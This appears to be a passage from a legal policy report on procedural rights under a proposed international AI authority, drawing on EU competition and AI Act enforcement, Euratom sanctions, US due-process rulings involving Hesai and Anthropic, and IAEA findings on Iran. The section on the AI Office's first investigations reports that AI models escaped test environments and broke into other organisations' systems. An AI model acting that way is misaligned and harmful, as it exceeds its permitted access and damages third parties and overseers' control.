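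Defenders of the Commission reply that the company gets its impartial tribunal afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights accepted a version of this argument in *Menarini* in 2011. Italy's competition authority had fined a company €6 million for fixing the prices of diabetes tests. The judges considered the fine serious enough to count as criminal under the European Convention, which would normally entitle the company to a court. But they held that an administrative body may impose such a fine if a court with "full jurisdiction" can then examine the facts and the law and change the penalty, and they found that the Italian courts had done this. In dissent, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque argued that the Italian courts' review was not full because they could not replace the authority's technical assessments with their own.

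A few months later, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether its own system of review was adequate. KME, a maker of copper tubes that the Commission had fined for taking part in a cartel, complained that the General Court had deferred to the Commission. The Court of Justice held in *KME* that judges must examine the law and the facts in depth, even where the Commission has discretion. It then found that the General Court had done so, although its judgment had repeatedly referred to the Commission's wide discretion. The principle is a good one, but KME had to accept that the General Court's review had been more thorough than its judgment suggested.

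Even full review leaves the company at some disadvantage. *KME* confirmed that the company has to identify the errors and support its claims with evidence, because the court does not generally look for mistakes on its own initiative. The decision also stays in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it. This is tolerable for a fine, because the company can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying at once, and if it pays and wins, the Commission has to return the money with interest. But if the authority wrongly bans a developer's model, the developer cannot recover its customers in the same way.

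Court review therefore answers the impartiality objection reasonably well for fines, but much less well for orders that stop a company from doing something. An AI authority could save time by letting one team investigate and bring charges, and have people who had not worked on the case decide on any lengthy pause or ban.

### What review changed for Intel

In May 2009 the Commission fined the American chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its dominance of the computer processor market. It found that Intel had given computer makers discounts on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their processors from it. It also found that Intel had paid some of them to delay or cancel products that used chips from its main competitor, AMD.

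The General Court rejected Intel's appeal in June 2014. In September 2017, the Court of Justice sent the case back because the lower court had not properly considered Intel's criticism of the Commission's economic test. The test was supposed to show whether the discounts could drive out a competitor as efficient as Intel. In January 2022, the General Court found serious errors in the test and annulled the entire fine. The Commission appealed and lost in October 2024.

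The finding that Intel had paid to delay AMD products still stood, so in September 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for those payments alone. In December 2025 the General Court reduced this to about €237 million, less than a quarter of the Commission's first fine in the case.

The courts do more than approve the Commission's decisions, since they examined a technical economic analysis closely enough to reject it. An AI authority's estimates of computation or danger would need the same scrutiny. But the appeal over the original fine took more than 15 years, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete, and the first court to hear it missed the point on which Intel eventually won.

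Intel was less successful with a complaint about procedure. Commission officials had interviewed a senior executive of Dell, a computer maker that bought Intel's chips, without properly recording the interview. The Court of Justice agreed that they should have recorded it properly, but rejected the complaint because Intel had not shown that a proper record would have helped its defence. This was difficult for Intel to prove because it had not attended the interview. An AI authority could prevent such disputes by recording every interview with an engineer or whistleblower, even if it later had to hide the person's identity.

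### Powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that its AI Office could now enforce these rules. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

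The European Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but does not have to. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

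The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article attaches no such condition to withdrawing or recalling a model, which is a much harsher step. A court would presumably demand good evidence anyway, because EU measures have to be proportionate, but an agreement for an AI authority should state the condition explicitly.

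The Commission's power is also stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the main rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model for an evaluation. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

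### A developer's rights under the AI Act

Article 94, which Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces, gives providers the rights that companies have under an EU law on product safety checks. According to *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company of it without delay, and explain the available remedies and their deadlines. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to be heard. If the matter is too urgent for that, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

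Fines have a more detailed procedure. Article 101 requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| | Competition case | AI Act case that may end in a fine |
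|---|---|---|
| Time for the written reply | At least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Oral hearing | Yes, if the company requests it | No provision |
| Hearing officer | Yes | No provision |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of turnover | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Court's power over the fine | Cancel, reduce or increase it | The same |

An AI developer therefore has somewhat weaker rights than a company accused of fixing prices. Its reply may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, excluding evidence in annexes. That limit seems generous, since it allows roughly the length of a short book. The lack of an oral hearing is a greater loss, because disputes about AI models often depend on how an engineer interprets a test, and a few questions can expose a misunderstanding that would be missed in two rounds of letters. The Commission could still arrange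 a meeting, but the regulation gives the developer no right to one.

Access to the file is better. After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the developer can obtain every document cited in them, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can generally see everything on the file unredacted, except the authorities' own confidential and internal papers, but they must promise not to show the material to the developer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the defence.

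These experts resemble the special advocates that some countries use for closed evidence, but the developer chooses them. In the dispute about stolen weights, an outside engineer working for the accused firm could check a competitor's confidential test results for flaws in the comparison, but could not discuss them with the people who had trained the model. After getting access, the experts have only a week to work out which of several thousand files matter and ask the Commission to release an edited version or admit another named person. The Commission will agree only if this is indispensable to the defence.

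The rules for evaluations are harder on the developer. The Commission may require access to the model's source code and weights, and may make the company switch off any logging that could track what the Commission does with the model. This is sensible because a developer that could watch the tests might prepare for them, but the developer may then be unable to check a damaging result until it receives the evidence. An AI authority should keep its own complete log and disclose it with the charges.

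The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluations. It must first consider their links with the developer and its competitors, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence, but the objection gives the Commission grounds to remove the expert only if the developer proves this "manifestly and unequivocally". For an engineer who recently worked for a competitor, a reasonable doubt ought to be enough, because replacing one expert costs far less than repeating a case.

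The EU's courts have more power over fines than over other measures. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out the principle that the courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, but Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction only over fines. If the Commission bans a model, judges can annul the ban but cannot replace it with a milder restriction of their own. A developer might also have to argue first that a "request" under Article 93 is a decision it can challenge. Its case would be strong, since ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

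### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations.

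By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. It was still assessing their answers but could open proceedings in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is a question of law, on which EU judges do not defer to the Commission, but it could take years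 to reach them.

In the meantime, the companies have to respond without seeing the case against them. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and request measures before it opens proceedings, but companies get access to the file only with the preliminary findings. NORI, the seabed mining company, had a similar problem when the Seabed Authority questioned it, and the judges ordered the Authority to explain its questions. A developer needs to know at least which incident and which duty a question concerns. It should not get the whole file at this stage, because it could use the file to shape its answers to fit the evidence.

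### Interim measures

In competition cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it reaches a final decision if a company appears at first sight to have broken the rules and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It has rarely done so. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* lists only two earlier occasions this century, against the data company IMS Health in 2001 and the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The General Court suspended the IMS Health order, which Houthoff thinks probably discouraged the Commission from trying again for nearly two decades.

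In the latest case, Meta introduced a policy on 15 October 2025 that banned competing general-purpose AI assistants from the business interface of its messaging service, WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December. On 9 February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), it sent Meta a statement of objections proposing interim measures, subject to Meta's reply.

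On 4 March, Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp but charged their providers a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban and issued a supplementary charge sheet in April (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and maintain it until the final decision (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The final decision has no legal deadline. Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May.

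Meta thus had two opportunities to answer before the order took effect, and the Commission had to respond when Meta changed its policy. The order came 120 days after the first statement of objections. A company could complete a large training run in that time, so an AI authority would need a faster timetable for a dangerous one.

The implementing regulation for the AI Act allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Unlike in competition law, the damage need not be irreparable. The regulation sets no expiry date for the measures and no deadline for opening proceedings.

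The right to at least 10 working days' notice may not help developers facing an interim ban, because it has an exception for urgency and interim measures are urgent by definition. If the Commission used the exception every time, no developer would be heard before an interim ban. A better rule would require the Commission to explain why it could not wait 10 working days in the particular case. The Commission could often wait if the model is not yet on sale.

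A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions them, and the Commission created them in a regulation that was supposed to supply procedural detail. The Commission could plausibly reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a company to restrict a model, but that power may not include ordering the company to do so provisionally. States drafting an AI agreement should put emergency powers in the agreement itself, where they can negotiate the limits.

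### The nuclear fuel firm

The Commission also polices a dangerous technology, nuclear energy, and has done so for much longer than it has policed AI. Under the 1957 treaty that created Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, it checks that companies do not divert nuclear material from its declared use. The treaty's sanctions, in order of severity, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, outside administration for up to four months, and the removal of nuclear material.

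According to a court order published by Sdu, a Dutch legal publisher, Advanced Nuclear Fuels of Lingen, Germany, told the Commission on 16 May 1990 that it had sent nuclear material to its American parent that month without declaring the export in advance. The Commission gave the company a chance to explain itself before deciding, according to its *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990). It found that the company had failed to give notice of the export and had broken the rules on inventory and operating records, as the text on LawPlayer, a legal database, shows.

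The Commission placed the company under administration for the full four months, from 21 August to 21 December, but only in matters connected with nuclear safeguards.

This is an attractive model for AI. If the firm in State A had kept poor records of its training runs, the authority could put an outside administrator in charge of the firm's computer logs and regulatory reports. The firm could continue its permitted work while the administrator obtained the evidence needed to determine whether the monitors had seen one run or two. This would be much cheaper than a pause costing $2 million a day, but it would not be enough if the run were dangerous.

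Euratom's rules on appeals favour the company more than ordinary EU law does, because an appeal automatically suspends the sanction unless the court orders immediate enforcement. When Advanced Nuclear Fuels appealed against being placed under administration for four months, the Commission applied for such an order, as *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (European Court of Justice, 1990) records. The court did not deal with the request until 7 December 1990, two weeks before the administration was due to end. It upheld the sanction on 21 January 1993, more than two years after the four months had run out (European Court of Justice, 1993).

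## Whether the hearing must come before the order

Under the Euratom treaty, a company that appeals a sanction can usually stop it from applying until the court rules. Most legal systems offer less protection during an appeal, so it matters a lot whether the target gets its hearing before the order takes effect or only afterwards. If the hearing comes afterwards, the target bears the losses from a mistaken order until it is lifted, when an earlier hearing might have prevented the order altogether.

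An authority can hear the target before issuing an order in some cases and afterwards in others. It can issue an interim order, which applies only until the authority has heard the target and reached a final decision. It can also give appeals suspensive effect, so that an order does not apply while an appeal against it is pending. For example, it could pause a training run at once and hear the firm within days, or hear the firm first and keep the pause in force during any appeal.

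### The Mathews test

American courts usually decide when a hearing must be held by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire. The Court held that it was enough to let him object in writing before the payments ended and have an oral hearing afterwards.

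According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge weighs the target's interest against the government's, which includes the burden of providing more procedure. The judge also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk.

Eldridge lost on most of these points. His benefits did not depend on poverty, unlike the welfare payments for which the Supreme Court had required a prior hearing in 1970. Medical reports were fairly reliable, and a letter could correct many of the errors in them. Oral hearings for everyone would have been expensive. If he won later, the government would pay him everything he had missed, but an AI authority could not restore a developer's lost lead.

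In the running example, the firm in State A has a large interest at stake, and the risk of error is high until the authority has seen the firm's logs. The burden on the authority is the danger of letting the run continue while it reads them. A 48-hour exchange of documents adds little danger if the run has two months left, but it could make the order pointless if the run finishes tomorrow.

Under the Mathews test, judges answer a list of questions but have no common unit for comparing the answers, so two careful judges can disagree. The test also leaves little room for the argument that a hearing is owed as a matter of respect, because it treats hearings mainly as a way to prevent mistakes.

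### When an emergency excuses delay

Courts readily accept a later hearing if a warning would defeat the order. The standard example is asset flight, in which someone who learns that the government is about to freeze a bank account empties it first. The judges in Kadi's case accepted this reasoning in 2008. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1974 about a yacht that officials seized without notice, since a warning would have given someone time to sail it away, hide it or destroy it. Garcia (2026) discusses the yacht case in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, an opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

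Waiting can also be dangerous even if the target doesn't act on the warning. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit upheld the closure of a Palestinian information office without an advance hearing because it thought foreign relations were too volatile for delay. This justification is easier to abuse, since almost any government can call a situation volatile.

European courts treat a first sanctions listing differently from a renewal. In a 2011 case about the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group, the EU's Court of Justice held that the EU may freeze money without warning the first time, but must give its reasons at the same time or immediately afterwards. When the EU renews the listing, the money is already frozen and surprise serves no purpose, so it must normally disclose the evidence and hear the target first. An AI authority could easily copy this by ordering a short first pause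 without a hearing and requiring a hearing before any extension.

In AI, the closest equivalent to asset flight is copying a model's weights. A firm that learns the authority is about to bar its model could send the weights abroad or publish them first. This risk justifies acting without warning, but only to order the firm not to copy or publish the weights. The authority could issue that order at once and still hear the firm before deciding whether to bar the model.

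### Hesai and the general appeal to national security

The US Secretary of Defense publishes an annual list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain federal contracts, grants and loans. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for self-driving cars, sued after the Secretary listed it in January 2024. That October the Secretary withdrew the listing and immediately relisted the company, partly based on evidence Hesai had not seen.

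On 18 August 2026, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously ruled for Hesai. The company first had to show that it had lost something the Constitution protects. Reputational damage alone was not enough, but the listing also made Hesai ineligible for government work open to other companies. Judge Garcia wrote that the Secretary therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond, at least in writing, before the decision became final. The ruling did not entitle the company to an oral hearing or to classified files.

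The government replied that the list served national security. The judges accepted that this could affect what the company was allowed to see, but said it did not by itself justify postponing the hearing. The government needed a "particularized" reason to do that. The government suggested that companies might use a warning to hide their links to a foreign government, for instance by moving assets into new firms. But it did not explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion, would do this.

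The government also argued that the omission was harmless because Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the outcome. The judges refused to require such evidence from a company that had never had the chance to answer the case against it. The EU's judges had been stricter with Intel over the unrecorded interview in its case.

Hesai's victory had little immediate effect. The D.C. Circuit left the listing in force while the Secretary corrected the procedure, and set no deadline in its opinion. The Secretary had already published a new list in June that included Hesai again.

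### Two rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic supplied Claude to the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company.

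Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and his department notified the company the next day. He used two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed that challenge there and brought its other claims in California.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The company knew that the Department disliked its contract terms but had no chance to answer the claim that it was a security risk. The Department set out its analysis in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

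The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Department has installed it. The Department must also test and approve any replacement model. Lin concluded that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if the Department had asked. The Department feared that future models might contain hidden flaws, but this was not urgent because the Department controls when it installs them. Secrecy did not prevent an earlier hearing either, since the government later put its entire file on the public docket.

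Lin expected many designations under section 3252 to be constitutional without a prior hearing, because the government would show urgency or the target would be a foreign company without constitutional rights. She separately ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a designation. An agency head may delay both if an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, but must then provide them as soon as practicable. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the due process claim failed because the Department had promptly told the company what it had done and why, then given it a fair opportunity to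 object. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

According to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026), the Department considered Anthropic's objections and reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. That was 91 days after it notified the company.

| | Hesai | Anthropic in California | Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Annual list of Chinese military companies | Two public directives and a designation under section 3252 | Exclusion under section 4713 |
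| What the company lost | Access to some federal contracts, grants and loans | All federal work, and business with military contractors | Work for the Department, directly or through its contractors |
| Chance to answer first | None | None | None |
| Chance to answer later | Access to the file after the decision | Reconsideration of the designation, but not of the directives | Reconsideration, ending in refusal |
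| Was a later hearing enough? | No | No | Yes |

### Why the courts disagreed

The difference between the Anthropic rulings is partly statutory. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a decision under section 4713, in which Congress included a procedure for urgent cases. Lin was reviewing broader measures, including presidential and ministerial announcements that offered no later hearing. But a statute cannot lower the constitutional minimum, so the two courts must also have viewed the need for speed differently.

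Lin concentrated on whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, while the D.C. Circuit majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model. The majority found that these restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It added that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would do what the Department needed. A prior hearing could have removed the worry about interference, but not the one about trained restrictions, because Anthropic agrees that it trains Claude to refuse some requests. The company could still have argued that the refusals were minor. Lin described one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic had dealt with it.

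Each side also has a reasonable argument about urgency. Hegseth announced his deadline three days in advance, and the Department later allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both facts suggest there was time to exchange letters. But the country was at war, and the Department could have had good reason to stop relying further on Claude immediately, even if removing it safely would take months.

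The D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai*, which three other judges of the same court decided 38 days earlier. The rulings are consistent if a Secretary's formal finding of urgency counts as the particularised reason that *Hesai* requires. That reading would make the requirement much easier to meet, especially if judges seldom question the finding.

The full D.C. Circuit may settle the point. On 13 October, Anthropic asked it to rehear the case, arguing that the Secretary had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse,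 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Whether the order applies during an appeal

In March, Lin blocked the measures in the California case while it continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the section 4713 designation. For months, therefore, only one of the two designations was in force, although both came from the same dispute.

Clearinghouse reports that the D.C. Circuit compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The court offered Anthropic a faster timetable instead, but its decision still came 200 days after the company filed its petition, longer than many training runs.

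The government had also argued that the court could not suspend the designation because section 4713's rules on judicial review do not mention a power to do so, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. The court avoided the question. States drafting an AI agreement should specify in the text whether the tribunal can suspend an order, since a tribunal unsure of this power will probably hesitate to use it in a dangerous case.

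Automatically suspending orders on appeal would be a poor general rule for an AI authority. A firm near the end of a prohibited training run could file a weak appeal and finish before the tribunal considered it. But if orders always stay in force during an appeal, the authority has little reason to hurry, and the firm may lose what it was appealing to protect. A better default for a pause order would be to keep it in force but require the tribunal to decide within a few days whether to suspend it. The order would lapse if the tribunal missed the deadline.

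Destroying chips calls for the opposite default. The authority can seal the chips to remove the immediate danger, so it loses little by waiting until the appeal is over before destroying them. If it destroyed them first and turned out to be wrong, the owner would lose them for good.

### A pause, a ban and a closure

The American rulings are only a rough guide to how an AI authority should treat developers, because they concern government purchasing. Hesai could still make sensors, and Anthropic could still train models and sell them to other customers. An order against development would take away the business itself, which strengthens the case for a prior hearing, but the need for speed is also greater because the order might prevent a far greater harm. The D.C. Circuit's 2014 decision in *Ralls* is somewhat closer. It required similar notice when a presidential order prohibited a private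 company from acquiring four others.

These are also rulings on the US Constitution, which would not bind an international body. A firm in State A would have a right to be heard before the authority issued its order only if the founding agreement granted that right, though a national court might require a hearing before the state carried out the order.

A short pause is the easiest order to justify without a prior hearing. If the authority could explain why it could not wait, it might pause the run for three days, send the firm its estimate immediately and examine the logs before deciding whether to extend the pause. A mistake would then cost the firm $6 million instead of $60 million. The 30 days that the MIRI drafts allow for emergency changes would be much too long for such a pause.

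Whether the hearing should come before a ban depends on where the model is. If the developer has not released it, the authority can forbid release and copying for a few weeks and hold the hearing first. If customers are already using it on the developer's servers, the authority could switch off the dangerous function, such as the ability to attack computer networks, until the hearing and leave the rest running. If the weights have been public for a year, a ban would achieve so little in its first month that there is hardly ever a reason to impose it before the hearing. If the developer published the weights an hour ago, the authority may have reason to act first, because an immediate order to the sites that host them might still prevent most of the copies.

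The authority should almost always hold a hearing before it closes a data centre, since the site cannot be moved and closing it harms every firm that rents capacity there. In an emergency, the authority can pause the suspicious run, and it can seal the chips if it fears that the owner will remove them. The other tenants should also have a chance to speak at the hearing, because one of them may be the customer whose permitted run the monitors mistook for part of a larger one.

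## How states contest breach findings by the IAEA and the OPCW

Hesai and Anthropic could take their complaints to judges who had no part in the original decision, while a state accused of breaking an arms-control treaty usually has to argue its case before other governments, which then vote. A state that loses receives a noncompliance finding, a formal decision that it has broken its treaty obligations.

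In the running example, the monitors' estimate that a firm in State A exceeded the computation limit is only an inspectors' report, which describes what they measured and what they could not check. The authority's council makes a finding if it votes that State A failed to enforce the limit, and it imposes a sanction if it then makes State A give up some of its chips. A finding alone does not require State A to do anything, but other governments and investors may react to it long before any sanction follows.

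### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called safeguards to verify that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. If the Board finds noncompliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

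The IAEA Board can also cut off the agency's technical help to the state, but only the Security Council can impose economic sanctions that bind every country. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* says the last steps can happen one after another or all at once. The Board can therefore find a state noncompliant and wait before reporting it.

Most disputes never reach a breach finding. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes several steps that allow the IAEA to seek clarification from a state before it takes a concern to the Board. These steps are probably the state's best chance to clear up a mistake, because technical staff are still handling the concern as a technical question and no government has yet taken a public position.

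The IAEA Board can find a state in breach by a simple majority of those voting, and abstentions do not count. The outgoing Board fills 13 of the 35 seats, mainly with the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. An AI council built the same way would nearly always include the governments with the strongest AI companies.

### The standard safeguards agreement

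An accused state's rights come from its own agreement with the IAEA. Most of these agreements follow INFCIRC/153, a model the agency published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

Paragraph 19 of the model lets the Board report a state to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons, even if the Board has not found that a diversion took place. This low threshold is justified because the state controls the sites and records and could otherwise avoid a finding by hiding them. But an innocent state may be unable to prove its innocence. If the firm in State A routinely deleted its computer logs after 90 days, State A might be unable to show that it had kept to the computation limit, even if it had.

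The Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide, and must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state can also ask the Board to consider any question about the agreement, and the Board must invite it to join the discussion. But the model agreement sets no timetable for these steps and does not entitle the state to see all the evidence.

If a state and the IAEA disagree about what their safeguards agreement means or how it applies, either can demand binding arbitration. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and these two choose a third. But paragraph 22 excludes disputes over a finding under paragraph 19 or any action the Board takes because of it. The Board can demand urgent action from the state while an arbitration on another point is under way.

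The exclusion makes sense in an emergency, because a state could turn its material into a bomb during arbitration. But it has no time limit, so arbitrators still cannot review the finding five years later. A narrower clause could let the Board act immediately and let arbitrators examine the facts afterwards. The state would still have to comply in the meantime, but a mistaken finding could eventually be corrected.

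### Iran and the finding of June 2025

The IAEA began asking Iran in 2019 about traces of man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites. In 2018, Israel's government had publicly accused Iran of hiding nuclear material at one of them, Turquzabad. Iran complained that the agency was relying on Israeli intelligence, but the inspectors had taken their own samples, so the case did not depend on that intelligence.

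Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to declare. The IAEA's Board rejected this on 12 June 2025 and found Iran noncompliant. The Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists three undeclared sites and concludes that they belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with the agency's questions about undeclared material. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons, though it did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

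The IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the motion, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Iran called the resolution political and said it would open a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025).

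This procedure compares well with UN terrorism listings on notice and reasons. Iran had known the questions for six years, and the Board had passed five resolutions since 2020 urging it to answer them. The June resolution identified the sites and the failures, and the Board published it along with the Director General's reports. Iran had less time to respond to the final, comprehensive report, which came out less than two weeks before the vote. But Iran already knew about the particles and had not explained them in six years, so more time would probably not have helped.

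The resolution records Iran's claim to have declared everything and dismisses it as inconsistent with the agency's findings, but the inconsistency is explained only in the technical reports. No independent body could then check whether the agency's scientists had interpreted the particles correctly.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The finding authorised neither attack, and the Board had not reported it to the Security Council. But the United States, which had helped write the finding, was now destroying some of the sites that inspectors needed to see.

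### The return of UN sanctions

The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in September 2025 came through a separate procedure. The Security Council had lifted them under a 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Any country still in the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the Council did not vote to keep the sanctions lifted.

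This "snapback" has the opposite effect to the reverse-consensus rule used with the UN Ombudsperson. Disagreement among governments restored sanctions on Iran instead of ending them, because any permanent member of the Security Council could veto further relief. No independent reviewer had to assess the complaint first. The rule prevented Russia and China from shielding Iran, but it also let the countries making the accusation restore the sanctions by themselves.

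Iran says the snapback was illegal, and Russia claims the resolution behind it expired on 18 October 2025. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the restored sanctions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Without a court to settle the question, some governments treat the sanctions as binding and others as void.

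### The referral of September 2026

The IAEA Board waited 15 months after its finding before reporting Iran to the Security Council. Meanwhile, in November 2025, it adopted another resolution asking for information about Iran's enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites might resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran by letter that, without declarations and access, the agency could not conclude that the declared material was still in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026).

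On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to restate its earlier finding against Iran. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), also stresses that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. On 9 September the Board approved the referral by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Some Board seats change every year, so the rise in votes against Iran does not necessarily mean that its arguments were losing support.

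Iran mainly argued that the attacks had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies had bombed the facilities and used the disruption as a pretext for the vote. The foreign ministry added that the resolution did not acknowledge the attacks and that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). In a joint statement with Russia and China, Iran argued that the referral had no legal basis and politicised a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

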